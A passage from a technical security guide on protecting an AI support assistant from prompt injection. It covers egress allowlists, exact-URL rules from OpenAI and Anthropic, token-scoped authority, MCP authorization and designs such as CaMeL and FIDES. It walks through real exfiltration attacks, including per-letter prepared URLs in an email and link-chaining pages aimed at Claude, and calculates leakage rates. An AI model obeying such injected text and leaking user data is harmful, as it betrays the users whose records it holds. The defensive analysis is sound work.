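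Other products start with a list of permitted sites chosen for convenience. Docker's *Policies* describes a "Locked Down" policy, under which the user must permit everything explicitly, and a "Balanced" policy, which already permits package managers, code hosts and the APIs of AI providers. Docker's documentation warns that permitting a broad domain such as GitHub's also permits whatever its users have put there. Kiro's *Internet Access* describes three access levels for the AWS coding agent, and even the lowest lets the agent copy projects from GitHub.

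Claude Code's defaults depend on where it runs. On a user's own computer, the sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and the list of permitted domains then starts empty. If the sandbox can't start, commands run without it unless the user or an administrator has also changed that setting. For cloud sessions, Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* lists more than 150 permitted entries under the default level, "Trusted". They include wildcards for Amazon's cloud domain and an error-monitoring service, both of which fail the test above. The session normally contains a copy of the user's code, and Anthropic tells users not to put credentials in its settings, which limits what an attacker could take. A team with confidential code should still replace the default with its own shorter list.

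The list also may not cover everything the agent can do. In Claude Code's local sandbox, the permitted domains limit shell commands but not the web fetch tool or MCP servers. In its cloud sessions, connectors to outside services work even if they aren't on the list, because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* reports a similar gap in Cowork, where web search and web fetch bypass the egress controls entirely, and calls it "documented but easy to miss". Administrators can restrict each of these tools separately. For Claude Code on a local machine, Anthropic suggests running the whole program inside a container or virtual machine, so that a single network boundary covers the tools, MCP servers and shell commands.

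## Allowing only addresses the model did not compose

For customers' links that an allowlist can't cover, the harness can check the exact URL instead of the site. If a URL existed before the conversation began, the model can't have written a customer's home address into it. The harness then has to check only where the URL came from, not whether the site is reputable.

Suppose a ticket contains a link to a small courier's page about one parcel. The harness saves the link when the ticket arrives and later lets the model open exactly that link. If injected text leads the model to add the customer's phone number to the end, the URL won't match the saved one, and the harness will refuse it. The harness only compares two strings, so nothing an attacker writes on a web page can change the result.

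OpenAI and Anthropic both use rules of this kind, but they accept different evidence that a URL is older than the model's request.

### OpenAI's public index

OpenAI described its rule for ChatGPT on 28 January 2026. It works as follows:

1. A crawler, which is a program that scans the web the way a search engine does, records the public URLs it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
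2. When ChatGPT is about to load a URL automatically, for example to open an article or display an image, OpenAI's software looks for the same URL in the crawler's records.
3. If it finds an exact match, ChatGPT loads the URL.
4. If it finds none, it either tells the agent to try a different website or shows the user a warning, and the page loads only if the user decides to open it.

The crawler has to be independent of the conversations. If the index also collected URLs from chats, a URL containing somebody's private data could enter it and pass the check from then on.

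OpenAI considered a list of well-known sites and decided that it was not enough. Besides the problem of frequent warnings, many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link that starts on a listed domain can end at an attacker's. Redirects do less harm under a rule about exact URLs. The redirecting site sees only the URL it received, and if that URL contains nothing private, the site has nothing private to pass on. (This assumes that the request carries no cookies, as with a simple fetch tool.)

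OpenAI aims to guarantee only that the agent will not "quietly" leak a user's data through the URL itself. A page in the index can still be inaccurate or contain harmful injected instructions, and the site can still try to manipulate the user.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) called the mechanism Safe Url. It covers the pages and bookmarks that an agent opens in OpenAI's Atlas browser, and the searches and page visits of OpenAI's Deep Research agent. Canvas and ChatGPT Apps, where the agent can create and use small applications, similarly run in a sandbox that detects unexpected communications and asks the user for consent.

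Such wide coverage is hard to maintain. OpenAI published a technical paper with the rule, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. Rehberger, reviewing the paper in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, considers the rule a significant improvement but warns that some OpenAI developers may not know about it and may build features without it. OpenAI's earlier check on images, from 2023, did not cover the iPhone app.

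### Anthropic's conversation rule

The web fetch tool that Anthropic released for developers in September 2025 can fetch a URL only if the URL has already appeared in the conversation. The URL can come from a user message, from the result of a tool that the customer's application runs, or from an earlier web search or fetch. The tool refuses any URL that Claude made up. Willison (2025) considered that refusal the most protective part of the rule, because it blocks the usual way of leaking data through a URL.

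However, a URL that appears in the conversation may still be one the model composed. Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, a newer Chinese-language version of the tool's documentation, explains that the fetch tool by default accepts URLs from the results of the customer's own tools, even when those results repeat text that Claude wrote. If Claude writes code that prints a URL and the customer's application runs the code, the URL comes back as a tool result and can then be fetched. An error message that quotes a URL Claude wrote has the same effect.

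Developers can fix this with the `url_sources` setting, which turns off a whole source or limits it to particular tools. They can list either the tools to include or the tools to exclude. Listing the tools to include is safer because any tool added later stays excluded until a developer permits it.

According to the newer documentation, the tool also refuses a URL that seems to contain a password or API key unless the same credential appears in the system message or in the text of a user message. A credential that appears only in a tool result isn't enough.

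| | OpenAI's rule for ChatGPT | Anthropic's rule for its fetch tool |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted evidence | The crawler found the URL, or the user typed it | The URL appeared in a user message, a tool result, a search result or a fetched page |
| Who can get a URL accepted | Anyone whose public page the crawler visits | Anyone whose text reaches one of those places |
| When it becomes acceptable | After the crawler's visit | Immediately |
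| If nothing matches | Another website, or a warning to the user | An error message to the model |

The entry about typed URLs comes from Rehberger, who understands that ChatGPT treats them as safe for the rest of the chat.

The crawler's index is the more independent source because an attacker has to publish URLs in advance and cannot tailor them to a conversation that has already started. But few companies have an index of the web. The retailer can build Anthropic's version in an afternoon because the harness already holds the conversation. The retailer then has to decide which parts of the conversation count as sources of allowed addresses, and customers' tickets often contain text pasted from somewhere else.

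### Leaks through prepared addresses

A model can leak data without composing a URL if an attacker gives it a set of URLs to choose from. By September 2025, OpenAI had barred ChatGPT from altering URLs, so it could open links only as it received them. That month, Zvika Babo of the security company Radware reported an attack that bypassed this restriction.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack in which a hostile email contained a ready-made URL for each letter and digit. ChatGPT opened the URLs that spelled out the private data, each exactly as it appeared in the email, and the site's owner could read the data from the requests. The user only had to ask ChatGPT to do something with Gmail, and OpenAI's servers sent the requests before the user saw any answer.

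OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025, almost twelve weeks after the report. According to the news article *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI*, ChatGPT stopped opening links from emails, with some exceptions, such as links in a well-known public index.

In July 2026, Ayush Paul published a similar attack on Anthropic's Claude chat app. The app's fetch tool could open URLs that the user had typed or a search had returned, but it could also follow links in pages it had already fetched. Paul's website told Claude that AI assistants had to identify their user by following links one letter at a time. The site generated further links during the conversation. It showed these links only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the site would have seen nothing odd.

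Willison (2026) reports that Paul extracted the user's name, home city and employer. Claude had this information because it remembers past chats. אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם's *The Read-Only Lie*, a post on a personal blog, adds that the user had never stated the home city and that Claude had inferred it from the name of a high school hackathon. A firm that estimates what an assistant could leak should therefore include what the model can infer from its records.

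Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally and did not pay Paul a bounty. It fixed the chat app by stopping the tool from following links in fetched pages.

Anthropic's products for developers still accept links from fetched pages by default. Anthropic extended the conversation rule to Managed Agents, its service for running agents, on 7 October (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). In Managed Agents, a link in an earlier fetched page counts, but a URL in the output of a shell command or an MCP tool does not. Developers who call the fetch tool directly can use `url_sources` to exclude fetched pages, and anyone whose assistant handles private data should do so. Since 20 October, an administrator can also turn off web fetch for an organisation or restrict it to certain domains.

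### How much one choice reveals

OpenAI's index makes prepared addresses harder to use but doesn't prevent their use. Rehberger points out that the owner of a large website or blog probably already has 36 pages in the index, enough for one per letter and digit. OpenAI also acknowledges this limit in its paper.

A defender can calculate the most such a leak could reveal. If the site's owner knows that the model will request one of N addresses, the request can distinguish between N possibilities, so it reveals at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A series of k requests can distinguish between Nᵏ possibilities and reveals at most k × log₂ N bits. With 36 addresses, each request reveals at most about 5.2 bits.

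Each of Paul's pages offered 27 links, so each request carried about 4.75 bits. אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם estimates that the attack took roughly 30 requests and carried about 143 bits in total.

For comparison, Anthropic's fetch tool accepts URLs of up to 250 characters. If a model could freely choose 200 of those characters, with 64 possible values for each, a single request could carry 1,200 bits. Under the exact-URL rule, with 36 addresses to choose from, the model would need at least 233 requests to send the same amount, which would leave a long trail in the logs.

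This is much less reassuring for short secrets. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, which is about 20 bits:

| What the model can request | Most it can reveal per request | Fewest requests for a six-digit code |
|---|---|---|
| One of 2 addresses | 1 bit | 20 |
| One of 36 addresses | 5.2 bits | 4 |
| One of 1,000 addresses | 10 bits | 2 |
| Any URL it can write | Hundreds of bits or more | 1 |

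One request can reveal whether a customer's file contains a note about suspected fraud, because the answer is a single bit. The formula also covers only the choice of address. If the model can choose to make no request, that adds one more possibility, and the timing of requests can also reveal information.

### Limits on repeated visits

Rehberger suggests that the harness could reduce such leaks by caching each page for a few minutes instead of contacting the site again, or by refusing to visit the same full URL twice in a session. Either would hinder a simple scheme that assigns one URL to each letter, since most names and street addresses repeat letters. Anthropic's tool already caches pages by default, mainly for speed, but Anthropic says the caching behaviour may change.

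Refusing repeat visits to an address barely lowers the theoretical limit on how much data can leak when there are few requests. Five visits among 36 addresses can reveal up to 25.8 bits with repeats and 25.4 without. An attacker can also avoid repeats by supplying more addresses. Radware's set already included separate addresses for each position in the text, so its attack didn't require visiting any URL twice.

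A cap on the total number of requests works better because it limits k directly. Anthropic's tool has a setting for this, `max_uses`, but no default limit. The cap applies to each turn separately, so an attack that spans several turns gets a new allowance in each. A harness that counts requests across the whole session would close this gap.

The firm can also watch for suspicious patterns of requests. Paul's attack made about 30 requests in a row to the same domain, each with a path one character longer than the last, and one proposed defense is an alarm for that sequence. Some ordinary browsing, such as reading multi-page documentation, looks similar, and an attacker could easily arrange the links differently. An alarm for many requests to a little-known domain would be cruder but harder to avoid.

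### Requests that need a new URL

Some useful requests need a URL that nobody has written before. A search form usually puts the search terms in the URL, so an agent that searches a shop's website has to compose one. A carrier's API might take a postcode as a parameter. An exact-URL rule blocks both requests, because it can't distinguish a search term from a stolen secret.

For an API at a fixed address, the harness can apply the same idea to the parameter. When the retailer's code builds a carrier's URL from a tracking number, it can require that the number appear in the ticket or in the customer's order. Injected text then can't make the model send a phone number instead. Open-ended search is harder to restrict. The firm can send all searches to one search company that it trusts with the search terms, and let the model open the URLs it returns.

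Private links, such as a link to a shared document or to the page for one customer's parcel, should not be in any public index, so ChatGPT will treat them as unverified unless the user supplied them. Anthropic's rule allows such a link if it is in the ticket, which suits the support assistant better. But if the link contains an access key and came from another tool, such as a search of the user's email, Anthropic's tool won't fetch it until the user includes it in a message.

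An assistant that refuses links in fetched pages can't go on to the second page of a long document. A public index handles that case well if the crawler has found the second page, but it may miss one published an hour ago. אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם suggests following links only on domains that the user has named in the conversation. That would suit a personal assistant but would help the retailer less, because the customer who names the domain may be the attacker.

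### Asking the user

When ChatGPT can't verify a link, it warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation and that they should proceed only if they trust it. The warning shows the URL, which the user can copy or open. According to OpenAI, in the rare cases where an attack has manipulated the agent into trying to send out information, Safe Url either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and has the agent try something else.

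A warning works best when the user can recognise the data. Most people would notice their own email address in a strange URL, but not if the model has encoded it. If the model leaks data by choosing among prepared addresses, every URL looks harmless, and reading the warning carefully won't help. OpenAI objects to the frequent warnings that site lists cause, but the same objection applies to its own warnings. The index reduces this problem because ordinary public pages load without a warning.

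The retailer's customers can't do this job, for the same reason they can't approve new sites. An assistant that works unattended has no user to ask. In both cases the harness should refuse to fetch the page and let the model continue without it.

### A rule for customers' links

The retailer could handle links in tickets like this:

1. When a ticket arrives, the harness saves the first three URLs in it and numbers them.
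2. The model asks for a link by its number, and the harness requests the saved URL. The model never writes a URL for this tool.
3. The harness opens each link at most once per ticket and keeps the text in case the model needs it again.
4. Links in the fetched pages don't join the list.
5. Each request still goes through the address checks and the egress proxy, which for this tool allows any public site.

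With three links that the model can open in any order, there are 16 possible sequences of requests, including making none, so the choice of links reveals at most 4 bits per ticket. But the retailer's form accepts any number of tickets, and each can reveal up to 4 more bits, so the harness should also cap the number of links it opens for one customer in a day.

The harness could reduce the 4 bits to zero by opening all three links itself before the model reads any private record, because the requests would then depend only on the ticket. But opening some links triggers an action, such as cancelling a delivery. Opening the links early would also put the outside pages in the model's input before its first call to the orders API.

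## Deciding whose authority an internal call carries

A call from the support assistant to the orders API passes every destination check, because the retailer built the assistant to make such calls. The retailer also has to check who the call is for and what it would do. Suppose the assistant can now change delivery addresses and cancel orders as well as look up orders. A request to cancel an order goes to the same machine whether the order's owner asked for it, another customer asked for it, or text on a tracking page led the model to make it.

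### Why a place on the network is not enough

Many internal services answer any caller on the private network because their developers assumed the firewall would keep strangers out. If an assistant on that network reads tickets from the public, strangers can influence the calls it makes.

The alternative is zero trust, which Rose and colleagues summarise as "Network location alone does not imply trust." A request from inside the company's network must meet the same security requirements as one from outside. The idea is older than their paper. The Jericho Forum was arguing against trust based on location in 2004, and John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust".

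Under zero trust, the orders API would authenticate each caller (establish who it is) and then decide whether that caller may make the request. Each caller gets only the access its task needs, and permission to use one service gives it no access to another. This stops many forged requests. If the fetch tool reached the orders API, the API would refuse its request because it would carry no credentials.

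The harness does have credentials, however, and the API can identify it correctly even while the model is following instructions from a web page. In 2020, two years before prompt injection had a name, Rose and colleagues warned of a version of this problem, in which an attacker might trick a software agent that manages network security into doing something the attacker had no right to do. They added that such an agent may need only an API key to log in, whereas a person would need a second proof of identity.

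### Three ways to give the assistant authority

The retailer can give the assistant its own powerful account, the current customer's permissions, or a token for one task. A token here is a digital pass that a program attaches to its requests.

| Arrangement | What a misled model could do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| One service account | Read, change or cancel any customer's order | Little to build, but the API's logs don't show which customer a call was for |
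| The customer's own permissions | Read, change or cancel any of that customer's orders | Customers must sign in, and the API needs rules for each customer |
| A short-lived token for one task and one service | Read the delivery details of one order | A service to issue tokens, a permission for each operation, and delays when a task needs more |

A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. The harness would use it for every ticket, much as Hardy's compiler used one licence for every file. Such accounts often rely on a static API key. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), from companies including OpenAI, AWS and Okta, call these keys an "antipattern" for agents in their IETF draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. Anyone who copies a key can use it, the key doesn't identify the caller, and companies find it hard to replace.

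*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, cites a demonstration in which researchers put text in a support ticket that could lead AI tools such as Cursor to expose private database tables. The tools were connected to an MCP server for the database company Supabase, and that server had direct access to the database. The guidance attributes the exposure to excessive tools and privileges.

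The retailer could keep the service account and have the harness add the signed-in customer's ID to every lookup, as in the fix for the shop chatbot that gave out other people's addresses. A misled model then couldn't reach another customer's order through the harness. But the orders API would still accept any request with the right key, so a bug in the harness or a stolen key could expose every order.

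When the model calls the orders API with the customer's own permissions, the API applies the same rules as when the customer uses the website. If a ticket comes from an unverified email address, the model can't access any orders, because nobody has signed in.

This arrangement protects much less when the user is a staff member. A support manager may be able to open every order, so an assistant with the manager's permissions is nearly as dangerous as one with the service account. The rule that David C relays also applies here, so when the manager asks for a ticket summary, the harness should use the permissions of the customer who wrote the ticket.

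The third arrangement takes more steps:

1. The customer signs in and opens a ticket about an order.
2. Before the model reads the ticket, the harness sends proof of the customer's login and of its own identity to an authorization server, the service that issues tokens.
3. The authorization server returns a token that names the customer, the assistant, the orders API and one permitted operation, and that expires in ten minutes.
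4. The harness attaches the token to its call. The orders API checks each of these details and confirms that the order belongs to the customer.

Steps 2 and 3 are a token exchange, which the Coalition for Secure AI recommends. Token exchange is part of OAuth, a family of standards that lets one program act on a user's behalf when it calls another. Another OAuth extension can limit the token to a particular resource, in this case a single order.

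The token's narrow permission protects against both a misled model and a thief who copies the token from a log. Its short lifetime helps against the thief, but it hardly limits the model, which can misuse the token within seconds.

The harness also has to choose the permission before anyone knows what the ticket will require. Model Context Protocol's security guidance suggests starting with low-risk read access and requesting more when a program first attempts a privileged operation. But if the harness obtained a wider token whenever the model tried to cancel an order, injected text could cause that by prompting the model to try. The wider token should depend on something the model can't produce, such as the customer pressing a "cancel this order" button on the website.

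The retailer should use the third arrangement for any operation that changes an order. If it has no authorization server yet, switching from the service account to customers' own permissions still prevents the worst outcome, in which one hostile ticket exposes every customer's orders.

### Tokens at an MCP server

Suppose the retailer puts a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server in front of the orders API so that the staff's AI tools can use the API too. Those tools call the MCP server, which calls the orders API. The July 2026 MCP specification has a rule for each call.

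The MCP server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it. Suppose a staff member signs in to an outside company's scheduling tool, which receives a token. If the MCP server accepted that token, anyone who broke into the scheduling tool could use it to read orders. An application must therefore name the server it wants to use when it requests a token, so that the authorization server can write that name into the token. Some authorization servers don't support this, but the MCP server must still verify that the token is meant for it.

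The MCP server also must not forward the token it received to the orders API. It has to use a separate one from the authorization server that protects that API. Model Context Protocol calls the forbidden practice "token passthrough" and gives several reasons against it:

- The orders API may assume that the MCP server has already checked the token.
- Its logs may attribute the call to the wrong program, which makes an incident harder to investigate.
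- Controls that depend on who is calling, such as a limit on the number of requests, may stop working.
- Someone with a stolen token could use the MCP server as a route to the data.

The guidance adds that a server which only relays requests today may need its own security controls later, and that separate tokens make those controls easier to add.

Dissanayaka (2026) writes in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that the July revision turned lessons from "audience confusion and confused-deputy failures" into firm requirements. A token's audience is the service it is meant for. Some MCP servers may not follow these requirements, so before relying on one, the retailer should send it a valid token for a different service and confirm that it refuses.

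### Consent for each application

MCP's guidance describes a version of the confused deputy problem in which an MCP server connects many AI applications to another company's API, such as an online calendar's. The server has registered with the calendar company once and uses the same ID for all the applications.

When a user first agrees to share the calendar, the calendar company stores a cookie in the user's browser so it doesn't have to ask again. If a different application later connects through the same MCP server, the calendar company recognises the server's ID and the cookie, and skips its consent page. An attacker's application could therefore get access that the user had granted only to the first application.

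The MCP server can fix this by asking the user for consent itself. It must keep a list of the applications each user has approved and check it before sending the user to the calendar company. If the application isn't on the list, the server shows a page with the application's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the token. The server must not record consent until the user approves, and it may send the result only to the exact address the application registered.

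The problem also depends on the server letting unknown applications register themselves automatically. MCP deprecated that form of registration on 28 July 2026, but servers that still support it need the consent page.

Companies can also make this decision centrally. The security vendor SlashID reports that an MCP extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization became stable on 18 June 2026. It moves consent from the individual user to the company's identity provider, the service that handles staff logins. Employees have fewer consent pages to judge, but one wrong decision by an administrator could affect many employees.

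Consent for each application keeps an attacker's application from using somebody else's approval, but it can't prevent harm from prompt injection in an application the user approved.

### Narrow operations

The retailer could give the model a single tool that sends any request to the orders API. Its developers wouldn't have to add a tool for each new function, but injected text could then reach every function, including any the team has forgotten about.

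The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that each tool have one clearly defined purpose. For a database, that means a tool that runs one prepared query instead of any query the model writes. The guidance lists overreliance on the model as a separate threat. Developers may build a permissive tool because they expect the model to use it properly, but an attacker may manipulate the model, or the company may later replace it with a weaker one.

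For the support assistant, three operations might be enough:

| Operation | What the model supplies | What ordinary code checks |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a delivery | One of the customer's orders | The order belongs to the signed-in customer |
| Change the delivery address | One of the customer's orders and one of their saved addresses | Both belong to the customer, and the parcel has not left |
| Cancel an order | One of the customer's orders | The order belongs to the customer, who pressed the button to cancel it |

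The model can only choose a saved address, so injected text can't make it send the parcel to a thief's house. The text could still make it send the parcel to the customer's old flat if that address is on file.

The ownership check matters most. Knowing an order number doesn't prove any right to see the order. Model Context Protocol applies the same principle to state handles, which are identifiers, such as a shopping cart ID, that a server issues and the model passes back in later calls. A server must not treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. It should store each handle with the user's ID, taken from the verified token, and refuse the handle if anyone else presents it. Random handles are harder to guess, but the server still needs this check because an attacker may obtain one another way.

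A token's permissions don't replace this check, because a token that permits reading orders may not specify whose orders. The guidance lists relying on these permissions alone as a common mistake.

These checks belong in the service itself. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* points out that an MCP server is a web API that accepts requests from any client that can send them. Hiding a tool from some users doesn't stop them from calling it. If the retailer removes "cancel an order" from the model's list of tools, it must also make the server reject the call.

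If the operations that read are separated from those that change something, most tickets can run on a read-only token. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends removing write permissions wherever reading is enough. The orders API should also never change anything in response to a GET request, which the HTTP standard reserves for retrieving information. Otherwise, a staff member's browser might cancel an order when it tries to load a ticket image whose URL calls the API.

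### Keeping credentials away from the model

Kasselman and colleagues state that a language model must not have access to the agent's credentials or to those for its tools. Otherwise, injected text could lead the model to use or reveal them. The model doesn't need to see them, because the harness can add the token just before it sends the request.

Credentials can still reach the model by accident, for example in an error message that repeats the request's headers. Code that the model writes and runs in a sandbox may be able to read any key stored there, so the retailer should keep keys outside the sandbox. Some links are credentials too, like the pre-authenticated download links that leaked from Copilot Cowork.

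Hiding the token from the model makes it harder to steal but doesn't prevent its misuse, because the harness attaches it to any permitted call the model makes.

### Recording who asked for what

Coalition for Secure AI recommends logging which tools the model chose, with which parameters, and which prompt led to the choice. It also wants each request to be traceable from the user, through any MCP servers in between, to the service that acted on it. For a delivery lookup, the retailer could record:

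- the customer's ID and the ticket number
- the assistant's own identity and version
- the operation and the order
- the outside pages that the model had read by then
- whether the orders API allowed the call

The ticket number lets an investigator find the prompt without the customer's message being copied into another log. The list of pages helps the investigator work out where injected text may have come from. This log should not contain the token, just as the proxy's log should not contain login headers.

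This information is harder to keep together when one agent passes work to another. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) observe in their draft, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, that existing audit systems often record isolated events without consistently showing who delegated what or what the user intended. They propose linking the user's intent, the delegation and the permission to the resulting action.

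### Standards for agent identity in 2026

Standards bodies are still working out how a token should represent an agent that acts for a person. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked for comments on a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. They asked how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and whether its permissions can change as it gains access to new tools and data.

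NIST also launched a wider AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to the consultancy IDMWORKS. The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the announcement of a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST now plans a project to demonstrate how organisations can identify agents and control their access. Under the concept paper's plan, the work will start with agents inside companies and may later extend to public-facing ones, so it may not cover the retailer's assistant at first.

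In an IETF draft, Kasselman and colleagues argue that an agent is a workload, a running program that needs its own identity, and that existing standards can meet most of its requirements. Each agent would have a unique identifier and short-lived credentials. When an agent acts for a user, the services it calls would use that user's identity in their decisions and record it in their logs. The IETF's working group on workload identity has adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, according to the original draft's status page, last updated in September. The group will now develop the text, which is not yet a standard.

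OAuth's token exchange has a field for the party acting on a user's behalf. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) finds that the standards don't define one consistent way to use this field across different kinds of token, so two services may represent the same agent differently. McGuinness proposes a common format. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, an earlier proposal to identify the specific agent when asking for the user's consent, has expired.

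The retailer runs both the assistant and the orders API, so it doesn't have to wait for these groups to agree. It can choose its own way to name the customer and the agent in a token and change the format later. A standard format matters more when the agent and the service belong to different companies.

None of these proposals yet solves the problem of choosing the permissions. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to turn a task, usually described in ordinary language, into a list of the access it requires, but they leave the method outside their draft's scope. If a model does the planning after reading a hostile ticket, it may request more access than the task needs. For the retailer, a fixed list of permissions for each kind of ticket would be safer.

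### When the user's own rights cause the harm

A model with exactly the customer's permissions can still use them against the customer. Suppose a customer asks why a parcel is late, and text on the tracking page leads the model to cancel the order. Under the second arrangement, the orders API would accept the cancellation because the token is valid, the order belongs to the customer, and customers may cancel their own orders. The test on the Fellou browser showed the same problem, as the browser used the user's own session to read the email title it sent away.

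Rose and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for stolen passwords, because an attacker with valid credentials may still reach whatever the account can. They suggest looking for unusual access patterns. That could catch an account that suddenly opens hundreds of orders, but not one that cancels a single late order, because that looks like normal customer behaviour.

A token that can only read one order's delivery details would prevent the cancellation, but some tasks need broader access. If the customer asks the assistant to rebook a delivery by following the steps on the carrier's page, the token has to allow a change, and the model has to read the page. The orders API can check whether the customer may choose a new delivery date, but not whether the date came from the customer or from whoever wrote the page.

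## Restricting what the model may do after reading outside text

The harness has a record of which pages the model read before requesting a change to a delivery, even though it can't determine whether any of them was hostile. It can restrict the model's actions after the model reads any outside text, which makes identifying hostile pages much less important.

This approach limits the kinds of tasks an agent can handle. The designs in a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft, ETH Zurich and elsewhere deliberately stop agents from "solving arbitrary tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*).

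### Three abilities that should not meet

The simplest version of the idea restricts which abilities an assistant may combine. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three that are dangerous together:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, by any route that lets an attacker's text or images reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry stolen data out

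An attacker can easily trick an assistant into leaking private data if the assistant has access to that data, reads text the attacker could have written, and can send information out. Removing any one of these three conditions prevents this kind of theft. A single tool can supply all three. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code, and create pull requests that exposed what it had read. Willison addressed his warning about this combination mainly to people who combine tools themselves, because a vendor can fix a leak in its own product but not in a combination that a user has assembled.

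Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a rule for developers. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent may have "no more than two of the following three properties within a session":

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

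A new session starts with an empty context window, so the model keeps nothing it read before. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent must not work autonomously. At a minimum, its actions need a person's approval or another reliable check.

The support assistant has all three, because it reads tickets, looks up orders, and can cancel orders and open links. Meta permits an agent to change configuration partway through a session, which might help here. The assistant could read the tracking page first, then lose its fetch tool for good, and only then look up the order. Any hostile text would still be in the model's input, but the model would have no way to send the order's details to a stranger. (The harness would also have to strip images and links from the reply.)

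Splitting the work into two sessions can still be unsafe, because if the first session reads the page and passes a summary to the second, the summary may include the page's instructions.

The trifecta covers only data theft. An assistant could avoid it and still be led by outside text to cancel an order, which leaks nothing. Meta's rule improves on this by including changes of state in its third property, C, but it permits A and C together. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (posting as simonw) objected that this pair can cause harm even without private data or sensitive systems. How much this gap matters depends on how broadly a team defines "sensitive systems". If the orders database counts as one, an assistant that can cancel orders already has B, and the rule applies. A team that counts only secrets as B would miss this.

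Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover false information in an answer, excessive privileges or the agent's own mistakes. The rule is also coarse, since one sentence from an untrusted source restricts a session as much as a hundred pages would.

### Denning's lattice

Labels let the harness apply the same idea to individual pieces of data. The method goes back to Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Each piece of data belongs to a class, and the classes have an order. Data may flow only to the same class or a higher one. Any two classes have a join, which is the lowest class at least as high as both, and anything made from data in the two classes is labeled with their join. A set of classes with this structure is a lattice.

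Costa and colleagues describe a small lattice that combines two distinctions, trusted or untrusted and public or secret. In the support system, a customer's ticket (untrusted and secret) is in the top class, and the published returns policy (trusted and public) is in the bottom class. The tracking page (untrusted and public) and a staff note about suspected fraud (trusted and secret) are in between, and neither is above the other.

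If the assistant writes a paragraph from the tracking page and the fraud note, the only class above both sources is the top one, so the paragraph is labeled untrusted and secret, however harmless it sounds. The harness can then block it from being sent to a public website because it is secret, and from triggering a cancellation because it is untrusted.

Labels can only become more restrictive, so in a long conversation everything tends to end up with the most restrictive label. The designs below try to prevent that by keeping outside text away from the model that makes decisions.

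### A planning model and a reading model

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model plans and can call tools, but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. Ordinary code passes things between them. A request to summarise the latest email would go like this:

1. The privileged model asks for the email. The code fetches it, stores it as a variable, and tells the model only the variable's name.
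2. The privileged model asks for a summary of that variable. The code gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as a second variable.
3. The privileged model writes a reply that contains the second variable's name, and the code fills in the summary when it displays the reply.

Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model only picks from a fixed set of categories, code can check that its answer is in the set and then pass it to the privileged model.

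Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build, worse to use, and worthless if a programming mistake lets outside text through. Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind found another weakness. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so anyone who can edit the notes may be able to substitute their own. The document would then go to the wrong person, even though the privileged model's plan hadn't changed.

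### CaMeL and FIDES

DeepMind's answer was CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". Willison (2025) explains it using a similar request in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

1. **Plan.** The privileged model sees the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. **Label.** A special interpreter runs the program. It tags each value with its source and with who may read it, and tracks which values came from which others. An address extracted from an email gets the email's tags.
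3. **Check.** Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as an ordinary Python function. A policy for sending email might require a trusted recipient. If the address came from the notes and isn't already known, the interpreter stops and asks the user.

Outside text can still affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step. This also makes CaMeL rigid. The privileged model can't plan for a request such as "do whatever is on my to-do list" because it would have to read the list first. Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date, which is one reason the DeepMind researchers said they had not fully solved prompt injection.

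FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. When a tool returns a result, the harness compares the result's labels with the label of the conversation so far. It hides from the model only the parts that would raise the conversation's label. In a list of emails, the model might see the dates but only variable names for the subjects and bodies.

The planning model can pass a hidden variable to another tool without reading it, or ask an isolated model about the contents. The harness can restrict the form of the isolated model's answer. A yes-or-no answer is too short to contain an instruction, so a policy may let the planning model act on it. If the planning model opens the variable and reads everything, the conversation takes on the variable's label and the harness blocks more of the later calls. The harness checks every call against the integrity and confidentiality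 rules before running it.

Both designs assume a trustworthy user. The retailer's customers are strangers, so its labels must include the customer as a possible author, and its policies must limit each customer to their own orders.

### One ticket with labels

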